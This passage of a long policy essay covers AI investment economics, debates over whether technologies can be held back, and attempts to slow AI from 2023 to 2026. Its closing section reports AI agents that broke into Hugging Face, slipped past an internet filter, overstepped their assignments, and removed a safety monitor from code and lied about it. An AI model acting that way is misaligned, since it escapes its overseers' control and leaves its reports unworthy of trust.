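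Total wages are far too high a measure of what AI companies could earn. Besiroglu said the immediate focus was office work, so much of the wage bill is out of reach until robots improve. Competition also forces prices down. If a program settles an insurance claim for 40 cents when a clerk's time costs $3, its owner earns at most 40 cents, and the insurer or its customers keep the difference. Total wages would also shrink if pay fell because machines could do the work. Besiroglu responded to worries about pay by saying that wages would rise because people would be worth more in roles AI cannot perform (Dyos 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*), but this is hard to reconcile with his company's aim of automating everything.

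Workers worldwide are paid $60 trillion a year. Suppose AI did a tenth of their work and its sellers charged a quarter of the wages it replaced. They would take in $1.5 trillion a year. If a fifth of that was profit after paying for all the hardware the work needs, they would make $300 billion a year. An investor who thinks this has an even chance can value it at $150 billion a year, more than the $139 billion a year that the 2026 equipment costs. At a one-in-ten chance, the value is only $30 billion a year.

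That sum leaves out timing and whatever AI earns in the meantime, but it shows a problem with the economic account. Whether the spending is sensible or reckless depends on the probability, which nobody can measure reliably. The account can therefore explain almost any amount of spending, provided the payoff is large enough and people believe in it. Expected profit is difficult to separate from belief in AGI, because that belief determines much of the profit people expect.

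### Fear of being left behind

If expected profit alone drives the spending, each company should decide for itself to cut back when returns disappoint. If the companies are mainly afraid of each other, they should keep spending despite poor returns for as long as their rivals do, and then cut back at about the same time.

Alphabet has good reason to fear losing its search business. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that revenue from Google Search grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first, and that investors worried AI answers were replacing searches. A low return on AI may still be worth accepting if the alternative is to lose the business that pays for everything else. This could be called profit-seeking, since avoiding a loss is worth as much as making an equal gain. But Alphabet faces that loss only because competitors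 are building AI, so an agreement that restrained all the companies would remove much of the reason to spend.

When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was asked in October about the cost of his plans, he said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He also expects Amazon's cloud business to reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years, so he is motivated by expected revenue as well as fear.

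Shareholders' reactions that month partly tested both explanations. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, their largest one-day fall ever, after it reported results that missed analysts' forecasts. It had just confirmed its 2026 spending plan and said that spending would rise significantly in 2027. Meta raised the lower end of its spending forecast. Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion, but blamed late deliveries by suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply. The companies announced these plans before the shares moved, so the plans can't show how managers respond to angry shareholders. The first plans made after managers saw the reaction should come with the companies' results early in 2027.

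Continued spending then would still be ambiguous. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it may keep buying chips because it has signed for them, as the momentum account predicts.

### Do the people who pay believe in AGI?

If belief drives the spending, the work should continue after disappointing returns, with whatever money believers can find. This account fits the laboratories better than their suppliers. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and the October count was zero for Amazon and Alphabet, whose executives talk about cloud customers and capacity.

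The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. On the day of the listing, Amodei vowed to take as long as necessary to make the company's AI systems safe and said it would not bend to business pressure. He and his six co-founders sold about $1.9 billion of shares, little more than 1% of their holdings, and kept a stake worth roughly $150 billion. People devoted to a mission would sell this little, but so would people who expected the price to rise, and banks normally discourage insiders from selling much in a company's first share sale. Amodei's vow will be easier to judge if keeping it ever costs shareholders a lot of money.

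### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, people buy an asset mainly because they expect to resell it for more, and its price stops reflecting what it will earn. Anthropic's value was certainly unstable. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to about $1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances, and some considered $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Two weeks later, its shares sold at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and on their first morning of trading that value briefly exceeded $2 trillion.

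Big companies often sell for about 25 times their yearly profit. At that multiple, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires $60 billion in yearly profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which excludes tax and some other costs, is running at $10 billion a year. Buyers are paying mostly for growth that has not happened yet. That is risky but not irrational, because revenue has been growing very fast.

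Circular financing, in which part of an investor's money can return to it as orders, is more worrying. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) describes how Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic while supplying its computing. Nvidia, which makes the chips, bought shares in the private sale. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends $8 billion of it on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $8 billion of new revenue, and its shares may rise because AI demand looks strong, yet no outside customer has paid anything. Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter from businesses and subscribers shows that much of the demand is genuine. But some of its largest customers are AI start-ups that depend on investors' money, and nobody outside knows how many.

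If this is a bubble, spending should fall suddenly when investors lose faith, and fall most at companies that need new money every year, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no older business to fall back on. Microsoft still has plenty of cash after its capital spending. British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, as Americans did on fibre-optic cable around 2000, but later owners bought the lines cheaply and used them for decades. Chips that last six years would leave less behind, though the buildings, power connections and trained engineers would remain. A crash might delay the largest training runs by a few years and then make them cheaper.

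Some investors have become choosier. Altimeter, an early investor in Anthropic, said it had reduced its holdings in companies that build AI infrastructure and had asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. Technology shares also fell after the American midterm elections in November, because investors expected the new Congress to restrict the industry. The fall supports the economic account on one point, since it suggests politicians can reduce expected profit before they pass any law.

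### Growth as a national aim

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better goods. If AI follows that pattern, investors could earn much less than they expected while the country still gained, and a state that wanted the gain would have a reason to keep funding the work.

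The ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and four colleagues see this wish for growth as the root of the problem. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* they argue that an economy organised around endless growth rewards companies for expanding, so AI companies compete for profit, data and market share at the expense of safety. Efficiency gains don't reduce the pressure, because companies use them to produce more. Their proposals include limits on data centres' energy use, budgets for computing, converting the main laboratories into non-profits under collective ownership, and a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

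The usual reply is that growth pays for what people want, such as hospitals, pensions and schools, which cost more each year. In an economy that doesn't grow, more for one group means less for another. O'Neill and his colleagues argue that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs. Psychologists disagree about this. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers found that for most Americans happiness kept rising with income well beyond a comfortable salary, though each extra dollar mattered less.

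Their account explains the race between companies better than the race between states. The Soviet Union had no profit-seeking companies and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. Non-profit status doesn't solve the problem either unless somebody else supplies the money, as OpenAI found when donations ran short. O'Neill and colleagues also fear that AI trained in a growth-driven economy would learn to pursue growth as a goal. This claim is weaker because companies train models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise national output.

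So far, studies have found large gains on some tasks but very little gain in the wider economy. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant let them resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the biggest gains among beginners. METR's 2025 experiment on experienced programmers working on code they knew well found that AI tools slowed them by 19%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no measurable effect on their pay or hours. All three studies used tools older than the agents of 2026, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

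Acemoglu calculated how such gains add up across a country in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). AI could affect about 20% of work tasks in the United States, and he assumed companies would find it worth using for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. It would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of roughly 0.7% over the decade. If AI reached twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be four times as large, still under 3%. Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AGI does most work and speeds up research, so they differ from Acemoglu's mainly on what AI will be able to do.

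Building data centres raises measured output before anyone uses them. The four companies' quarterly capital spending rose by $94 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. That is $376 billion at a yearly rate, or a little over 1% of American output. The contribution to American growth is smaller, because many of the chips come from Taiwan and some of the data centres are abroad. Growth measures the change in output, so this contribution would disappear if the companies kept spending at the 2026 rate, and it would turn negative if they cut back. A government that worries about next year's growth figure therefore has a reason to resist a slowdown, even if AI has not yet made most workers more productive.

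## Technologies that were held back, and the claim that AI cannot be

A government that worries about growth may not want to slow AI down, and the founders of Mechanize think no government could do so for long. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that bans and subsidies can only delay the stream. On their view, AI will one day do whole jobs whatever anybody decides, and a company can only choose whether to hurry it along or wait for others to build it.

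### Telephones, Aztecs and substitutes

Their argument begins with inventions that several people made at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method the aluminium industry still uses. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the norm.

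Barnett and colleagues explain the pattern by the way inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope until someone had learned to grind lenses, but once the last prerequisite is in place, the invention soon follows. They estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

They also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will eventually find.

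People have held some technologies back, but the essay argues that this is easy when a good substitute exists. Governments could regulate nuclear power heavily because coal, gas and dams also make electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so several countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. The essay also gives examples of controls that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but within a few years it had spread over the internet in software. Human cloning looks like an exception, but a clone takes decades to grow up, so nobody who made one would gain an advantage soon.

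These qualifications reduce the stream metaphor to a narrower claim, that somebody will develop any technology that quickly gives its users an overwhelming economic or military advantage. Barnett and colleagues think AI is such a technology because it could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, so a country that refused it would fall far behind.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's restraint achieves little. Suppose four equally good laboratories each have a one-in-five chance of making a discovery in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 59%, so the average wait is about 1.7 years. If one laboratory gives up, the wait rises to about 2 years, roughly four months longer. If three give up, it rises to five years, and if all four do, nobody makes the discovery. The history of the telephone is therefore good evidence about what happens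 when one person stops, but weak evidence about what happens when everyone does. Bell and Gray also had the same customers in mind. Both had been looking for a way to send several messages along one telegraph wire, which the telegraph companies would have paid well for.

The comparison with the Aztecs is weaker. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them like mules and did not use wheels either. The usual explanation would mean that local surroundings decided which technologies were worth having, while Drago's view would mean that a society ignored a useful tool for centuries. Either way, the two civilisations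 both developed farming, cities and kings but not on the same timetable, and the timetable matters most to anyone who hopes to slow AI.

### Why competition matters more than the invention

Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, defends a more careful version of it. He explained his view on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025, when he was directing Google DeepMind's work on frontier safety and governance. He argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies, whereas historians who reject determinism often say that a technology merely opens a door. In Dafoe's account, any group can ignore a new technology until another group gains an advantage by using it. Then the rest must adopt it too, or lose resources to those who have.

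The theory is about long periods. Scholars who study one invention closely find people arguing, choosing and making mistakes, while those who study centuries find regular trends. Dafoe thinks both can be right, much as wind explains the ripples on the sea and the Moon explains the tides.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. From the early seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers under central control and, by his account, paid them not to make guns. For more than two hundred years Japan did not try to keep up with European weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogun had fallen, and the new government was sending people abroad to learn Western industry.

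Dafoe exaggerates when he says the Japanese forgot how to make firearms. The historian David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes villagers who kept guns throughout the period, largely to protect their crops from wild animals. But Japan did stay out of an arms race for two centuries. As Dafoe's interviewer observed, it could do so because it was an island and hard to invade.

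Restraint can therefore last a long time where competitors are weak or far away. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era and that people now share more of a common culture. He still thinks a warning about falling behind an adversary can sway politics in almost any country, but he says that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of AI to what is safe. Barnett and colleagues treat the pressure to compete as a fixed feature of the world, whereas Dafoe thinks it varies.

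Dafoe is less hopeful about choosing the order in which technologies arrive. People could in principle have invented the seat belt before the car, but planning such a sequence requires finding two developments that are both nearly possible and foreseeing the consequences of each. He says that anyone who could reliably identify the next possible development could build a very good business on it. The market may also supply the safer technology without help. Researchers worried about AGI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Dafoe guesses that it arrived perhaps two years earlier than it would have otherwise.

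He thinks breakthroughs have a time window. The main ideas behind neural networks were of little use until compute became cheap, and once it is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment until someone finds the missing step. A limit on compute could therefore delay a discovery, but probably not once the computers needed for it are common.

### Four restraints

If competition determines whether a technology can be held back, restraint should last when nobody gains much by breaking it and collapse when somebody does. Four technologies that people held back provide a test of this prediction.

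| What people held back | Beginning | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Seven months, then safety rules that loosened over several years |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos | December 2015 | Almost three years, until one scientist broke ranks; no other known births by the end of 2025, apart from his |
| An American supersonic airliner | March 1971 | More than 55 years |
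| Mirror-image bacteria | December 2024 | Still in force, though nobody can build one yet |

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, producing what is known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments they thought most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody is known to have defied the request. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous.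 The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

By then people hoped to make money from the technique, and the rules came under pressure. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard group took its experiment to a British military site at Porton Down because the American rules required a maximum-security laboratory. The start-up Genentech built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover, instead of copying it from human cells, and won the race in 1978. The institutes relaxed most of the restrictions over the next few years, as the experiments continued without signs of harm.

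The pause delayed biologists' riskier experiments by a few months. They could work on less risky genes in the meantime, and they expected to resume the paused work. Nearly everyone able to do the experiments belonged to one small profession and relied on public grants. Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this, since they agree that people can delay a technology.

Forty years later, the same profession faced a similar question about editing human embryos. By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR, had made it cheap to cut DNA at a chosen place, and a change to an embryo can pass to the person's descendants. That March, Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. In December an international summit called it irresponsible to do so until the method was safe and there was broad agreement in society. Despite these warnings, He Jiankui, a biophysicist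 in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that a woman had given birth to twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

One man broke the agreement, but nobody rushed to follow him. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it. By the end of 2025, American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman had invested in one of them.

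Few families lose much by the restraint on editing embryos. Most couples who risk passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and clinics could already stop a father with HIV from infecting his child, so there has never been strong demand to break the agreement. Strong demand might arise if editing could reliably make children healthier or cleverer than others, though parents and countries would still wait some twenty years for the advantage.

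The supersonic airliner is a harder test, because the United States gave it up while two rivals went ahead. President Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am took options on Concorde, which Britain and France were developing. The government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing an American competitor and forecast sales of about 500. Opponents objected mainly to the sonic boom. In 1964 the government had flown jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test public reaction, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. Economists doubted that the aircraft would be profitable. In March 1971 Congress narrowly voted to end the funding, although President Nixon wanted to continue.

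The American government had spent roughly a billion dollars on its supersonic airliner when the project was cancelled, and Boeing, which was building the aircraft, laid off thousands of people. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but only 14 flew for airlines, and they burned far more fuel per passenger than Boeing's 747. The Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for about seven months. The American cancellation has lasted because ordinary jets were a better business, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But officials in 1963 believed that the country must not lose this race, and they were wrong. People who say they must race to build a technology are predicting how valuable it will be, and they may be as wrong as those officials were.

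Scientists acted earliest on mirror-image bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror-image bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could probably escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria. They recommended that nobody create one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the work.

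The commercial loss is small because the main hope is for medicines that the body breaks down slowly, which need mirror molecules rather than living mirror cells. Some chemists worry that limits will spread to the molecules. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet been able to break the agreement, and it shows little about how well such agreements hold. It does show that people can object before anyone has built the facilities and trained the staff who would have a stake in continuing.

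### When the benefit was large

In all four cases, the benefit was small, distant or available in another way. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which people had passed up something more valuable, and called these cases "resisted technological temptations". Its studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

The kind of geoengineering that worries people most would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that this would cost about $2.25 billion a year for the first fifteen years, which many governments could afford. No government has tried it. In 2021, objections from the Saami Council and environmental groups stopped Harvard researchers from flying a balloon in Sweden to test their equipment. The researchers ended the project in 2024. There is no close substitute, because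 cutting emissions works much more slowly. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone and take the blame for droughts that followed. It would gain no advantage over its rivals, so the competitive pressure Dafoe describes is missing.

American utilities cancelled every nuclear reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for about thirty years. Slower growth in demand and rising costs mattered as much as protest, but regulation was one reason costs rose. France kept building reactors and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them. The United States often used coal instead, which kills far more people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. The case fits the argument from substitutes, but it also suggests that a country will accept a much worse substitute.

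In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them to learn within weeks whether it works. More than 30,000 people offered to take part in such trials during the Covid pandemic in 2020, but the first one began in Britain in early 2021, after ordinary trials had already shown that several vaccines worked. Covid was killing around 10,000 people a day by the end of 2020, so even a few weeks would have mattered a great deal, and a country that got a vaccine first could have reopened its economy first. Researchers disagree about how much time a challenge trial would have saved, since companies still needed safety data from thousands of people and had to build up production. The delay is still hard to reconcile with the argument of Barnett and colleagues, because the advantage was large and immediate and rival countries were competing for it, yet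 researchers everywhere followed the usual ethics of medical research for about a year.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has made the widest search for such technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he wrote that people had delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, many of which their contemporaries thought inevitable. His survey included about 160 candidates, though he said many needed much more investigation.

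Some technologies that seem to have been held back may have failed for ordinary reasons. Historians have argued that early electric cars lost to petrol cars because of fashion or accidents of investment, but weak batteries may explain it just as well. Dafoe thinks scholars often exaggerate the role of such accidents. A list of technologies that people held back also can't show how common restraint is without a matching list of tempting technologies that people went ahead with.

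### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues say the true test is technologies with no substitute, and give nuclear weapons as the example. The early history supports them. The American monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949. Britain, France and China had tested bombs by 1964, and India and Pakistan, which regard each other as enemies, did so later. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all.

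The later history of nuclear weapons is less favourable to the claim that AI cannot be held back. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. In 2004 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make one. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan started programmes and stopped. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century.

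Barnett and colleagues could reply that American protection was a substitute for having nuclear weapons, which is largely true of South Korea and Taiwan. It's less true of Brazil and Argentina, which suspected each other of secret programmes. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear sites, and neither has built a weapon. Even where American protection was the reason a country didn't build a bomb, Washington offered it partly to stop allies from building them.

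The history of nuclear weapons doesn't fully support either side. Nobody prevented the first bomb, and the great powers kept theirs. Governments were much more successful at limiting how many other countries built one, through inspections, security guarantees, threats and control over enriched uranium. That record offers little comfort to people who think the first AGI would be decisive, but more to those who worry about many reckless builders.

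President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attack. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States kept to its decision anyway, since it had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

### Can the thesis be proved false?

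Drago calls the Mechanize doctrine technocalvinism, after John Calvin's teaching that God has decided in advance who will be saved. His most serious charge is that no evidence could count against it. If a technology is developed, Barnett and colleagues can say this shows it was inevitable. If it isn't, they can say it gave no decisive advantage or, if it did look valuable, that too little time has passed, as they do about cloning.

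Maas makes a related complaint in *No True Scotland*, though he is not writing about Mechanize. He says determinists tend to dismiss inconvenient past societies as not being true technological civilisations. He considers possible definitions, such as having monuments or outlasting one's neighbours, and finds each either circular or arbitrary. The most plausible definition would count only the societies that led towards the Industrial Revolution, but historians disagree about its causes, so they cannot agree on which societies those were.

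Robert Heilbroner, the cautious determinist discussed earlier, gave the best answer to this. He later wrote that technical change looked more contingent before capitalism, because no "economic force field" guided it. If markets now push every society towards whatever is profitable, we can learn little about software from toy wheels in ancient Mexico. Maas thinks the two eras differ only in degree. A determinist can't use Heilbroner's argument to dismiss the restraints of the last sixty years, because they took place in market economies.

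A defender of Mechanize could repair the thesis by defining its terms in advance, for example by claiming that if a technology would give a firm or a country a large advantage within ten years, and no available alternative comes close, somebody will be using it within ten years of its becoming feasible. Evidence could refute this version, but the airliner, embryo editing and geoengineering do not, because each fails one of the conditions. Challenge trials come close to refuting it, at least if ten years is too long to allow for an emergency that lasted two. The repaired claim is a reasonable generalisation with few clear tests, and it is much weaker than the claim that the future is already written. It also allows a ten-year delay, and most people who want to slow AI would be pleased with a much shorter one.

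Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. For a long time nothing could compete with coal and oil, but governments subsidised wind and solar power for decades before they were profitable, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply, and both are now competitive. He puts the renewable share of electricity at close to half, although it was about a third of the world's supply in 2024. Barnett and colleagues can reply that renewables spread because they became cheap, which fits their theory, and that the world still burns enormous amounts of coal. But their argument depends on whether a technology has a substitute, and here governments and engineers deliberately created one. Drago wants people to do the same for AI by investing in systems that help workers instead of replacing them. He has a commercial interest, as a founder of Workshop Labs, which is building such systems,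 and he says he can't guarantee that they would stay competitive.

He also asks why Mechanize's founders need to persuade anyone, since their essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. This point is weaker, because a person can believe that something will happen eventually and still want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they do, because they expect cures for diseases and great wealth. But if speed is worth working for, delay must also be possible and have consequences.

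*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, responds to the Mechanize founders' comparison of technological progress to water running downhill. Water does tend to run downhill, he writes, but much of it sits in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live largely without modern machines. How a change happens may also matter more than where it ends. He thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India killed hundreds of thousands. He admits that if technology is delayed, people will die whom it could have saved, and he expects many pointless fights against useful machines such as self-driving cars. But a faster transition leaves society less time to prepare, and he wants the founders to defend choosing speed instead of presenting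 themselves as having no choice.

Another reply is that one person sometimes changes the course of history. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. *Human agency at stake*, which accepts that automation is inevitable, objects that such arguments attribute history to the will of powerful individuals rather than to impersonal forces. Petrov's decision may have prevented a war, but it didn't hold back a technology, and the missiles stayed in place. His decision supports the view that the outcome of an AI transition could vary enormously, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can prevent one.

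The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity's ability to act together could change. He concedes that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now, but says a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose among technologies. Barnett and colleagues draw their examples from centuries in which no such civilisation existed, though neither Kulveit nor anyone else can point to one today.

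### What AI shares with the technologies that waited

The most important difference between these technologies and AI is money. Berg and his colleagues agreed to pause two years before Genentech was founded, when few of them could expect to get rich from the experiments they postponed. Frontier AI companies already take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and their employees own shares whose value depends on the next model. Chemists could also give up the mirror bacterium and still make medicines from mirror-image molecules, but no substitute is in sight for an AI system that can do nearly any job.

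However, the present model can substitute for the next one. Customers who had to wait a year for a better system would keep using the one they have, much as passengers kept using ordinary jets. If every company waited, the main drawback would be a delay in whatever the new model made possible, which might include new medicines.

Biology also had a clearer line that people agreed not to cross. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is one deliberate act, and so is assembling a living mirror cell. AI systems improve gradually, and companies disagree about which ability would be dangerous. Governments could limit the compute used for training, which they can measure, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

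Like nuclear weapons, AI depends on something scarce. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, which all need machines from the Dutch firm ASML, so there are fewer suppliers than there are for uranium. This scarcity may not keep powerful models out of reach for long, because training methods have been getting about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, and many more organisations could afford those. A limit on chips would have to fall steadily to keep the same models out of reach.

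Finally, many of the people who build AI have warned about it, as Berg and Adamala did about their own research. Berg could postpone his experiment because he ran his own laboratory and nobody had invested in the result. An AI researcher who has similar doubts can resign, but the company will usually hire a replacement and carry on.

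## Attempts to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

AI researchers who worry about their work have more often signed letters than resigned. The letters changed little before 2026. That year OpenAI and Anthropic, which had more to gain from moving quickly than almost anyone, began postponing their own work, usually for weeks at a time.

### Six months, from March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that covered all the main developers, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but no laboratory agreed to the pause.

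At least one company seems to have met the terms for a while anyway. Three weeks later, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A company that has just finished a large model spends months improving and selling it before it needs the next one. Outsiders can't easily tell that gap from a deliberate pause, and this became a problem again in 2026.

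Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone much, and he compares studying their dangers to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, so he thinks even a year or two more would now greatly reduce the risk. His argument is fair for laboratory research but weaker as a reply to the rest of the letter. Its signatories also wanted auditors, regulators and liability rules, and people could have started on those however crude the models were.

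In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a later statement that asked for much less. It was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it committed them to nothing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Hinton and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, signed, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not.

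### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out safeguards for increasingly dangerous models and committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced those safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

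A company with a small lead is more likely to lose it by being cautious, as in the race model of 2013, but leads are small in a crowded field. A company that is a few months ahead can always say its lead isn't significant. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called that "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival never would.

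Anthropic held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from February to June, though it had not promised to. No other restraint by Anthropic that spring set it back as much. Amodei later estimated on X that the delay had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. But a company can withhold a finished model from customers and still use it for its own research, so this kind of delay slows sales more than progress. An unauthorised group got into Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

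### OpenAI stops three times

In July 2026 employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and two months later Amodei used the phrase in the title of his essay. Employees can put pressure on these companies that outsiders can't, as OpenAI's employees did to its board in 2023. Amodei describes a milder form of that pressure, in which he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such remarks, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates will give whatever reason makes them look like a good fit.

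OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of hacking ability. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. According to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model.

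The second pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also gives unauthorised internet access as the cause, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

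In the third decision, OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In October OpenAI also disclosed that an agent running on the earlier GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, The Vanguard USA reported (*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

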